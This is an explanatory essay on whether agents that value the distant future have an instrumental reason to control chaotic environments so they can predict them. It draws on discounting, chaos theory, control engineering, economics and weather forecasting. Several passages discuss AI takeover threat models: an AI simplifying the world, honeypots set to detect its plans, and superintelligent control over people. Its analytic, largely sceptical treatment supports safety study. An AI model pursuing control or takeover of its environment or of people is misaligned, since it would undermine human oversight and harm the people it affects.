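# Do agents that value the distant future have reason to control their environment in order to predict it?

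## What prediction, control and a long time horizon mean

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it values. Some agents value outcomes that are years or decades away, so their plans have to hold up for that long. Parts of the world are hard to forecast that far ahead because they amplify small disturbances until a detailed forecast is worthless. An agent could respond by controlling those parts, since it would then know roughly how they will behave. Do far-sighted agents therefore have a general reason to control their surroundings, and would capable AI systems act on it? The answer draws on chaos theory and control engineering as much as on AI safety.

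A couple planning a September wedding in March faces the same problem on a small scale, because they cannot find out what the weather will be that afternoon. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about ten days than a guess from the local climate record. The couple can go by the climate record and accept the risk, keep a tent on call and decide in the last week, or rent a hall, where they know the temperature six months ahead because a thermostat will control it. Renting the hall does not help them predict the weather, but for the price of the rental they can control the temperature of one room and no longer need a forecast for the party.

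### Agents, rewards and discounting

The usual mathematical model of such choices is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it in discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects them. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because the boundary between the two "represents the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

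One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or recharge. The reward is 1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and the robot has to be rescued, and 0 for recharging. A robot that maximized only its next reward would never recharge.

The discount factor, γ, determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step the reward is delayed. The agent maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all future rewards count equally, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Suppose that searching brings in three cans per step and waiting brings in one, that a search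 on a full battery runs it down half the time, and that a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. When the battery is low, waiting forever is worth 1/(1−γ), while recharging whenever necessary and otherwise searching is worth 3γ/((1−γ)(1+γ/2)). The second value is larger when γ exceeds 0.4, so the robot recharges even if it discounts later rewards fairly heavily.

The time horizon, meaning how far ahead outcomes still matter to the agent, is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, and the first 100 rewards carry about 63% of the total weight. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists this quantity, along with the numbers of states and actions, among the parameters that determine how much data a learner needs. Other conventions give somewhat different figures. For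 example, *General Discounting versus Average Reward* counts the steps until the weight has halved, which gives about 13 steps for γ = 0.95, compared with 20 from 1/(1−γ). It also considers agents whose horizon lengthens with age, and suggests that people are somewhat like this, since someone aged k seldom plans more than k years ahead.

The time horizon implied by a discount factor γ depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of a hundred hours for an agent that acts hourly and a hundred days for one that acts daily. Ordinary engineering already calls for agents with very long horizons. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) interprets γ as the probability that a process survives each step. For an industrial plant with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, it calculates a γ of about 0.999998, which corresponds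 to a horizon of about 56 years.

### Three meanings of a long horizon

Here, a long horizon means that the agent values the distant future. The phrase can also mean planning depth, the number of steps ahead that the agent computes. If a chess program's only reward comes from winning, it values nothing except the end of the game, but it can calculate only part of the way there and has to estimate the rest.

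Planning further ahead does not always help an agent. *POMRL* (2022) examines agents that learn a model of their environment from limited data and then plan with it. When data are scarce, such an agent does best if it plans with a lower discount factor (γ) than the one that defines its real objective. It gives up some distant rewards, but the errors in its model accumulate less. As the data grow, the best planning horizon lengthens. An agent that cares about the distant future can therefore have good reason to plan as if it cared less while its predictions are poor. Some of the theory ignores this. POWER, a measure of how much a state is worth on average over many possible goals, assumes an agent that calculates perfectly whatever its γ.

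In discussions of current AI, "time horizon" usually refers to an agent's competence rather than how much it values the future. The evaluation organization METR publishes a "task-completion time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading this as the time an agent can run on its own, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours. A system could complete a month's programming work without valuing anything beyond the end of the job, and an agent with γ near 1 could be unable to do any task longer than a minute.

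### Chaos and the limit of forecasting

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but small differences in its state grow exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such systems are nonlinear and never settle into a repeating cycle. The bounds matter because exponential growth alone does not make a system hard to forecast. The gap between two savings accounts that start a dollar apart also grows exponentially, but their balances are easy to predict. A chaotic system keeps folding back into the same range, so two histories that start out almost identical become unrelated.

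The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states move apart. If the initial error is δ₀, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt). A standard example, called Bernoulli's shift in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016), doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part, and repeats. Any error doubles at each step, so λ = ln 2. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so someone who knew only the first twenty digits knows nothing about the number after twenty steps.

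Setting the error equal to the largest error one can tolerate, Δ, and solving for time gives the length of a useful forecast:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the typical difference between two random states, T is the predictability limit, after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics. Those statistics may still be useful, as the climate record is for the wedding couple. T depends only logarithmically on the initial error, and *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* concludes that λ essentially determines T. In Bernoulli's shift, measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten steps, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

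Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of at least L = 5 cm between them. If the ball is launched twice, along parallel lines a tiny distance d apart, it strikes the first disk at points whose surface angles differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so the two paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other and are at least 2Ld/R apart by the next disk. With these dimensions that distance is 5d, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

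An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m in the ball's position, the size of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², about 244 million, over 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit a disk dead center would miss it. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by log₅10, or about 1.4, bounces. Improving the precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimeter to the size of an atom, extends it only from about three bounces to about twelve. Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out going much further, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. People disagree about what this implies for skill at the game, as opposed to forecasting.

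Real systems follow the formula only loosely. *Predictability* calls it too naive for any realistic case, since λ is an average over fluctuating growth rates and strictly applies only to infinitely small errors. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in measurement should add almost 17 days to the forecast. Yet a 2019 study they cite found that such an improvement would extend skillful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days in total. The early model was crude, but the atmosphere's smallest errors also grow fastest, so each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the last.

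AI weather models largely lack this effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li et al., 2026) explains that the models learn from data that leave out small, fast motions, so they pick up the influence of those motions on large weather patterns without inheriting their rapid error growth. How far ahead a model can forecast depends partly on how much detail the forecast has to include. Pangu-Weather, an AI model, forecasts usefully for 9.3 days in 24-hour steps but for only 2.0 days in one-hour steps.

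Using dates in 2020 for which the weather was already known, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecasts tracked what had happened. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21% at most. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions and got similar improvements, so part of the original gain probably came from compensating for the model's own errors. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions without knowing the outcome. The two-week limit on forecasts looks less fixed than it once did, but a month is still very short compared with a horizon of 56 years.

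### Forecasting a system that someone is steering

The formula applies when someone measures the system once at the start and then leaves it alone. A feedback controller instead measures the system repeatedly, each time adjusting its action to keep the system near a chosen state. If corrections are a time τ apart, an error grows by a factor of e^(λτ) between them, and each correction reduces the error before it starts growing again.

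Suppose someone could nudge the pinball after every bounce and put it back on its intended line to within a tenth of a millimeter. By the next disk the error would grow to half a millimeter or a little more, and the next nudge would reduce it to within a tenth again. The ball would still be on course after a thousand bounces, although any forecast made at launch would fail by the twelfth. The nudges don't change λ, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the ball's path and also determines how often a controller has to correct it.

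According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), this works only if the controller can apply influences of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and can apply them faster than the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, before the divergence has grown large. AI Impacts estimates that controlling the weather would require new inputs every day. Some systems can be controlled without measuring them. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, normally chaotic, that a rapid vibration forces into a steady upright position.

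A forecast for a controlled system also depends on the controls. "The hall will be at 20 °C in September" holds only while the heating works, and only someone who knows the setting can make this forecast. Control moves the uncertainty from the temperature to the fuel use without removing it. Nobody can tell in March how hard the heating will have to run on a particular afternoon in September, because that depends on the weather outside.

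### Instrumental reasons

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. The soda-can robot gets no reward for recharging, so its reason to recharge is purely instrumental. It would have the same reason if its task were to collect bottles or map a building. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful to agents with a wide range of goals. A stronger reason can outweigh an instrumental one, as when the tent is cheaper than the hall.

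Predictability may be a means of this sort, but it is different from getting one's way. A hall at a steady 5 °C is as predictable as one at 20 °C, but too cold for most events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) nevertheless proposes that reducing chaos is an instance of instrumental convergence. On this view, any intelligent being that designs or plans has a bias toward making the world less chaotic, whatever it is planning for, because planning is easier in a more predictable world.

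## The case that agents will make the world predictable by controlling it

Kaj Sotala's *Simplifying the environment* (2016) anticipated AI Impacts' remark about planners and chaos. It lists simplifying the environment, which makes it easier to predict, alongside familiar convergent instrumental goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources. Sotala gives the example of Go, which is harder than chess because it allows more moves and because a single stone can change the game drastically in ways that are hard to know in advance. Simplifying saves computation, so Sotala suggests that the drive to simplify may be a special case of the drive to think better or to acquire resources.

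This reasoning does not depend on chaos or a long time horizon. A Go player can see the entire board, so a player with enough computing power could foresee everything except the opponent's choices. Extra computing power helps much less in a chaotic system, where forecasts fail because measurements are inexact. More capable agents may therefore have less need to simplify something like a Go position, but they would need to control a chaotic system almost as much as before.

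Several of Sotala's examples are things people already do, such as constructing buildings with a stable indoor climate or, in programming, hiding a system's details under layers of abstraction to have less to think about. His one example from AI is weak. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, supposedly gave up points to reach simpler positions. When a commenter asked whether anyone had observed this, Sotala replied that people had offered it as an explanation for AlphaGo's narrow wins, but that he had seen no source he could formally cite. Narrow wins are poor evidence that AlphaGo prefers simplicity, because a program that maximizes its chance of winning gains nothing from extra points.

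The same commenter objected that risk aversion explains some of the other examples, such as Sotala's point that people buy insurance even when they know it loses them money on average. If someone owns $200,000 and has a 1% chance of losing $190,000 of it in a fire, the average loss is $1,900. If the owner's welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, insurance is worth up to about $5,900 to them, even though it doesn't make the fire easier to predict. The commenter argued that people rely on habits and conventions to save the effort of deciding each time, and suspected that the drive to simplify was part of a broader drive for efficiency. Sotala called these good points.

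Researchers in AI planning had explored a similar idea in the 1990s. Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities instead of having to discover them. In *The stabilization of environments*, Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) sorted these regularities into six kinds. Some involve arranging the physical world. People who always keep their socks in the same drawer never have to search for them, and an agent that always restocks a supply can use it without checking first. Regular mealtimes similarly stabilize a schedule, so less of the day has to be planned.

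Other regularities are the agent's own habits. One of the three researchers always flew to conferences as late as he could and left as late as he could on the last day, so he could plan a trip without knowing anything about the program. This is closer to adapting than to controlling, because the habit made his plan independent of the details but left the conference as unpredictable as before.

Stabilizing one thing can also make another worse. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh gives the example of chimpanzees that leave good nutcracking stones in places they often use. This saves them a search, but the stones may reveal the chimpanzees to predators.

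AI Impacts observes that designed objects tend not to be chaotic. Engineers make solid parts run along tracks, and city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. Designers keep chaos where it is useful, as in dice and the mixing of fluids, so even a completely engineered world would contain some. AI Impacts is unsure how much its point matters, and lists instrumental convergence among the arguments where chaos theory may not change anyone's decisions.

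### The argument in steps

None of these authors starts from the distant future. Combined with a long time horizon, their reasoning gives the following argument:

1. Outcomes in the distant future matter to the agent.
2. To bring them about, the agent needs plans based on reliable expectations about the conditions those plans will meet.
3. Where these conditions depend on chaotic systems, the agent cannot have reliable expectations beyond the predictability limit.
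4. Controlling those systems makes the expectations reliable again.
5. The agent can afford the control, and gains more from it than from the alternatives.

If all five premises hold, the agent has an instrumental reason to control the chaotic systems on which its plans depend.

The best established of these claims is that chaos rules out reliable expectations, although some plans need only long-run statistics. The other claims need testing. Theorems about power-seeking bear on whether caring about distant outcomes makes control more valuable. An agent has less need for reliable expectations if it can do well by adapting as events unfold. Control theory and experiments with physical systems can show which chaotic systems an agent could control, and how much effort that would take. Even if every premise is true, only experiments with learning agents and trained AI systems can show whether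 they act on this reason to control their environment.

### A simulated agent that controls chaos in order to predict it

Hübler and Pines (1993), in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, simulated an agent for which control does restore prediction. Its environment is a single number, y, between 0 and 1, which changes at each step according to a rule called the logistic map:

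yₙ₊₁ = p yₙ(1 − yₙ)

When p is between 1 and 3, y settles to a single value. As p rises above 3, y alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight, and above about 3.57 it is chaotic except in some narrow ranges of p. Hübler and Pines add a little random noise, and in most of their runs they set p to 4. At p = 4, λ = ln 2, as in Bernoulli's shift.

The agent typically records the last hundred changes in y and fits a curve to them to forecast. Its prediction error is the average squared miss divided by the variance of the noise, so the best possible score is 1. If the agent only watches, the error is multiplied by e^(2λ) for each further step it forecasts, or by four at p = 4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.006. By this formula, an agent that predicts the next step as well as possible will typically miss by about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it forecasts seven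 steps ahead, which makes the forecast nearly worthless.

The agent can also switch on a control. It first chooses the sequence of states it would like to see, x₁, x₂ and so on, which Hübler and Pines call its goal dynamics. At each step it then adds a push to the environment:

Fₙ = xₙ₊₁ − f(xₙ)

Here f is the agent's model of what the environment would do by itself. If the environment is at xₙ and the model is right, the push takes it exactly to xₙ₊₁.

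Suppose p = 4 and the agent wants to hold y at 0.5. Left alone, the environment would jump from 0.5 to 1, so the agent applies a push of −0.5 at every step. If noise moves y to 0.51, the map takes it to 0.9996 and the push brings it back to 0.4996, so the error shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0004.

The agent applies the same push whatever the value of y, so this is not feedback control. The push works because it keeps y near 0.5, where the logistic map brings nearby states closer together. The same method could not hold y at 0.8, because the map drives nearby states apart there.

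When the control succeeds, the prediction error stops growing exponentially with the length of the forecast and stays below a fixed bound. The bound is small if the control remains stable for a long time. In one run, the agent turned on its control after 1,100 steps, and its error soon fell significantly.

But an agent that keeps the system steady sees only a narrow range of states, so it learns little about the others and its model can become badly wrong. Hübler and Pines therefore recommend a goal that moves through the entire range, even chaotically. Although an onlooker cannot predict the sequence, the agent can, because it generates the sequence itself.

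Hübler and Pines gave their agent one objective, accurate prediction. It tries changes at random, more often when its error is large, and keeps the ones that reduce the error. The simulation therefore supports the claim that control is a means to prediction, but it provides no evidence that prediction is a means to anything else, since the agent's objective doesn't favor a y of 0.5 over 0.6. The simulation also puts no penalty on control, although a constant push of 0.5 is half the width of the range. Hübler and Pines acknowledge that economic applications would have to include the cost of control, and other methods of controlling chaos need much smaller pushes.

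When there are two agents and only one controls the environment, both usually predict better than they did before, provided that the controller's goal is not chaotic. If both try to control it, the environment generally follows the more complicated of the two goals, and the losing agent predicts much worse than the winner. The loser can usually improve its predictions by giving up its attempt at control, so an agent that wants predictability may do best to let another agent control the environment. The most durable arrangement has one controller whose goal is just short of chaotic, which makes it complicated enough for the controller to keep control against most challengers but regular enough for the other agent to predict.

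### Firms that manage their markets

Large companies face a similar problem when they commit money years before they have anything to sell. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1967) argued in *The New Industrial State* that this pushes them to control their markets. He compared two Ford cars. Henry Ford and his partners formed their company in June 1903 and had a car on the market by October. They could take ordinary steel from a warehouse and shape it the same day, and they quickly fixed the brakes and the cooling when customers complained. The Mustang of 1964 took three and a half years to prepare and cost $59 million in engineering, styling and tooling. For about the last 18 months of that period, Ford could not easily have switched to a different car, because the tools and parts were useless for anything else.

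Galbraith reasons that a firm planning only days ahead can assume the future will be much like the present. A firm that commits itself years ahead has to forecast the conditions in which it will sell, and then take steps to make the forecast come true. It can buy its suppliers. An oil company that acquires its own wells, for example, replaces uncertainty about the price of crude with smaller uncertainties, such as the cost of drilling. A firm can also sign long-term contracts that fix prices and quantities. If it is as large as General Motors, it can influence its suppliers, because they depend on it, and its customers, through advertising. A small producer such as a Wisconsin dairy farm cannot influence the prices it pays or receives in this way.

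Galbraith suggests that firms try to control only some of the uncertainty they face. They ignore it when little is at stake, as with the price of flatware for the cafeteria, and large firms can absorb some losses. General Dynamics survived losing $425 million on jet airliners because it also sold missiles, submarines and telephones. He argues that firms seek control because they have committed early to something they cannot easily change. An agent could value the very distant future without making such commitments, and keep its plans as easy to change as Ford's were in 1903.

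Skidelsky (1996), in *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, summarizes Galbraith as arguing that giant firms could secure an uninterrupted level of earnings by controlling their social environment. Milton Friedman (1977), in *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease*, reports that the economist Harold Demsetz tested for this steadiness in several ways and did not find it. One test examined the shares of 13 large defense contractors, which should have been especially secure because the government was their customer. From 1949 to 1964, their annual returns fluctuated about 21% more than those of randomly chosen portfolios of the same size. Demsetz also found no sign that the kind of firm Galbraith described had steadier profits than others.

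The same volume quotes Frank McFadzean of Shell, who said that none of the company's forecasts had been right over the years and that its largest errors were usually in prices. It also quotes the economist James Meade, who complained that Galbraith never explains why the separate plans of many large firms should fit together. The economics blog Digitopoly (2017) lists the ten most valuable American companies of 1967 and 2017, and only the oil company now called ExxonMobil is on both lists.

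Galbraith's son, the economist James K. Galbraith, defends the book in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*. He argues that the later decline of some firms does not prove they never had power. In his view, Japanese manufacturers succeeded in America because one planning system had intruded on another's territory, and free markets had little to do with it. This resembles the contest between two controllers in Hübler and Pines's simulation, in which the loser's predictions get worse.

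Most of the evidence against Galbraith concerns whether firms succeed in controlling their markets. Firms in volatile industries have the most to gain from control, so they can have a strong incentive to seek it even if their profits remain unsteady. But if some of the largest organizations in the world could not make their own earnings predictable, control is a less certain route to reliable expectations than it appears in a simulation with one variable.

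### When simplifying backfires

Governments have simplified forests, farms and cities to manage them. AI Impacts compares its proposed bias to the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned versions of such things tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is largely about how such schemes failed. In one of his examples, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which made timber yields easy to calculate. The first generation of trees grew well, but the next did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil fertile.

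Sotala sees a related difficulty for an AI that tries to take over the world. The AI could start with what people already know about how the world works, but if it then destroyed much of that world, it would be left with an environment that nobody had studied, which might have fewer parts and still be harder to predict. Sotala adds that people often simplify their surroundings by building more structure, such as houses and insurance contracts, so an agent that wants predictability need not want to remove structure from the world. He finds it unclear how an AI would simplify the world, and thinks the world is already so complicated that even a superintelligence would struggle to make a takeover plan reliable.

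Rivals can give an agent a reason to make things more complicated. Sotala argues that an AI that thought it could handle complexity better than its competitors would want to preserve or increase it. The commenter on his post mentions encryption, lies and the ink that squid squirt at their enemies. Someone who encrypts a message can still read it, so encryption makes the world less predictable only for other people. But Go players who predict that they will lose a simple game sometimes complicate it for both sides, hoping to get lucky.

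Sotala suggests that people could use complexity as a defense against AI. They could set up what he calls "active honeypots", which would make human responses much harder to model. An AI might have to remove these before it could take over, and trying to remove them would alert people to its plans.

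## The case that chaos defeats long plans, however capable the planner

Sotala doubts that even a superintelligence could make a takeover plan reliable, which suggests a wider objection. An agent may need a long plan to gain control of its surroundings, and that plan's success would depend on markets, rivals and other things that are hard to forecast. If chaos defeats long plans in general, it defeats this one too, and caring about the distant future gives an agent little reason to attempt it.

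### A ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits how well any agent can do some tasks, however intelligent it is. They define a superintelligence as something with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as one likes, bound only by the laws of physics. It could not play tic-tac-toe much better than people do, because people already play almost perfectly. They think it also could not do much better than people at certain very hard tasks, because no agent can do them well. Their main example is forecasting a chaotic system beyond its predictability limit.

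People who make this case are replying to the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace, who claimed in 1814 that a mind with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the entire future. Even if Laplace was right, nobody can have such exact knowledge, because every instrument has finite precision and no system is completely isolated. A more intelligent forecaster can reduce the error, but in a chaotic system this extends the forecast only a little.

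Beyond the limit, a forecaster can usually still use long-run statistics, as the wedding couple can use the climate record. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might calculate such statistics better than people do, but they warn that in some systems even the statistics are unpredictable. The statistics may change chaotically over time, or small initial differences may determine which of several kinds of long-run behavior the system settles into. The couple would face this problem if their town's climate could switch without warning from Rome's to Oslo's.

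Heninger and Johnson are especially interested in whether human brains are chaotic. A review by AI Impacts describes chaos in single neurons, small networks and sense organs. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the neurons of a retina respond to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes, their response repeats every second flash, above 12 it repeats every fourth, and above 15 it is chaotic. The logistic map in Hübler and Pines's simulation becomes chaotic through the same kind of doubling.

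During an epileptic seizure, the brain's electrical activity is clearly chaotic, and forecast errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the brain a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only six to ten seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody can completely predict or control a human brain. A controller would have to intervene more than once a second, and microscopically in at least some places inside the brain. If so, an agent can neither forecast the people in its environment in detail nor make them fully predictable. But this depends on chaos amplifying atomic disturbances until they affect behavior. If those disturbances average out at some intermediate level, such as the firing of neurons, then the disturbances that affect behavior come from outside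 the brain, where someone else may be able to control them. AI Impacts thinks the amplification likely does reach behavior in some important parts of the brain some of the time, but admits that this is hard to show.

Heninger and Johnson infer that even a superintelligence might struggle to gain precise, long-term control over a person. A commenter on their essay replied that people manipulate one another all the time without being superintelligent. Swindlers don't need to predict what a particular victim will think, as long as enough of the people they write to send money. Chaos in the brain may protect people from complete control, but it protects them much less from ordinary influence.

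### Where extra intelligence stops helping

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that superior intelligence is most useful for short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, and that some AI systems may carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that such a system would defeat people who have AI tools. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm has a decisive advantage only if AI is also much better than people at long-term strategy.

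Barak and Edelman doubt this because even the best forecast, if it looks far enough ahead, is no better than a simple baseline that anyone can use. Before that point, forecasters need more skill and data to do as well as possible the further ahead they look. In weather forecasting, heavy computation helps most with forecasts of days to weeks. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in business and politics, where outcomes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. They claim that these systems are similarly sensitive to small differences, but not that they meet the formal definition of chaos.

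Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, reported in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), as evidence that engineering, law and medicine demand more cognitive ability than running a company or holding political office, although leaders make longer-term decisions. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. In another set of Swedish scores, chief executives of large companies are only about one standard deviation above average, or roughly in the top sixth. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* likewise reports that doctors outscore top executives.

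These scores are weak evidence about long-term planning. The men took the tests at 18 or 19, long before most of them could have held leadership positions. Dal Bó and colleagues studied whether democracies choose able politicians, and found that Sweden does. Ability rises at each step from unsuccessful candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament are as strongly selected for ability as people in elite occupations.

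Leaders also need other qualities, and selecting people for several traits lowers their average on each. If a board picks someone three standard deviations above average on an equal mix of four unrelated traits, that person will typically be only 1.5 standard deviations above average on any one of them. We also cannot infer from human scores what would happen far above the human range, where the argument about superintelligence applies.

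Barak and Edelman also think long-term goals are hard to train into a system by trial and error. If a reward arrives only at the end and each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps but only about 0.004% get through 1,000. The difficulty may not always grow this fast. The writer Gwern Branwen cites work by Hilton and colleagues (2023), who found that the amount of experience a learner needs is the sum of one part that doesn't depend on the horizon and another proportional to it.

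Chess counts against Barak and Edelman's idea that people with AI tools will keep up with AI working alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. But Barak and Edelman acknowledge that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human player would no longer contribute anything. This doesn't refute their claim about strategy in the real world, because chess has no hidden information or chaotic weather.

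### How far ahead weather forecasters can see

Both essays use the weather as an example, and AI has improved weather forecasts considerably since they were written. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. That improvement would have taken about ten years at the previous rate of progress. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September the model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm tracks by as much as 30% at five days, but had only matched those of storm strength.

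In October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted a track toward the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning.

The model looks up to 15 days ahead and generates 1,000 possible scenarios for each cyclone, compared with 50 the year before. Forecasters can use these to estimate the odds better, including those of rare disasters, but they still don't know which scenario will happen. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, warns that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Lowry explains that human forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency, because people base costly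 decisions such as evacuations on each forecast. Anyone with a plan that is hard to change has a similar reason to want consistent forecasts.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, find that AI models now rival physics-based models up to about a month ahead when scored on the probabilities they assign. AI models can still do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which are missing from their training data. Projections for decades ahead instead estimate how the statistics of the weather will respond to changes such as rising greenhouse gases. Heninger and Johnson's warning about changing statistics applies here, but such a change need not be chaotic, and forecasters can anticipate part of it if they understand its cause.

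Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts in hindsight. This improved all 732 forecasts they tried, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They define the limit of predictability as the time after which adjusting the starting conditions no longer helps, whereas most earlier research measured how long two nearly identical states take to become unrelated. By that older standard, GraphCast, the model they used, is still chaotic, because small differences double about once a day. A forecaster who slightly misses the best starting conditions will therefore soon lose most of the benefit.

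*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to forecasts of the atmosphere's full state, and that slow, large-scale patterns stay predictable for longer. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show how much detail can matter in a simple chaotic model with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained one neural network on all the variables and another on only the slow ones, sampled less often. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in the second network than in the chaotic model itself, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate than the first network's. An agent that cares only about large-scale outcomes may therefore be able to predict further ahead than one that needs the details.

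The history of AI forecasting is also a reason to distrust precise claims about how far chaos limits forecasts, because it shows that people who reason from chaos can badly misjudge the limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40 years of them. Even so, the best hurricane model has gained about a day of lead time, which is little help to an agent planning decades ahead.

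### Futures that nobody can calculate

Laplace's imaginary mind, with perfect knowledge of the present and unlimited computing power, could still forecast an ordinary chaotic system. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes systems that even this mind could not forecast. In 1990 Cris Moore designed an imaginary pinball machine whose bumpers make the ball perform a computation. The digits of the ball's starting position encode the input, and the ball leaves the machine only if the computation finishes.

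Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a computer program will ever finish. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, no general procedure can determine whether Moore's ball will come out. Separate groups of researchers proved similar results for an imaginary quantum material in 2015 and an idealized fluid in 2021. No general procedure can determine whether a rubber duck floating in that fluid will ever reach a given region.

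These results add little to the case against long plans. They depend on infinite precision or infinite size, whereas anyone could in principle predict a finite system by listing all its possible configurations. They also rule out only a method that works in every case, so a particular machine may be easy to predict. Moore and some other physicists consider infinite idealizations too useful to dismiss, but in any real machine ordinary measurement error would ruin the forecast before these limits mattered.

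### How experts play pinball

Heninger calculates that nobody can forecast a pinball's path beyond about 12 bounces. Yet good players keep the ball in play for much longer. He explains that they catch it with the flippers and then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. This avoids the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically, and Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game". He thinks this supports the idea of a ceiling, because even experts succeed by avoiding chaos instead of mastering it.

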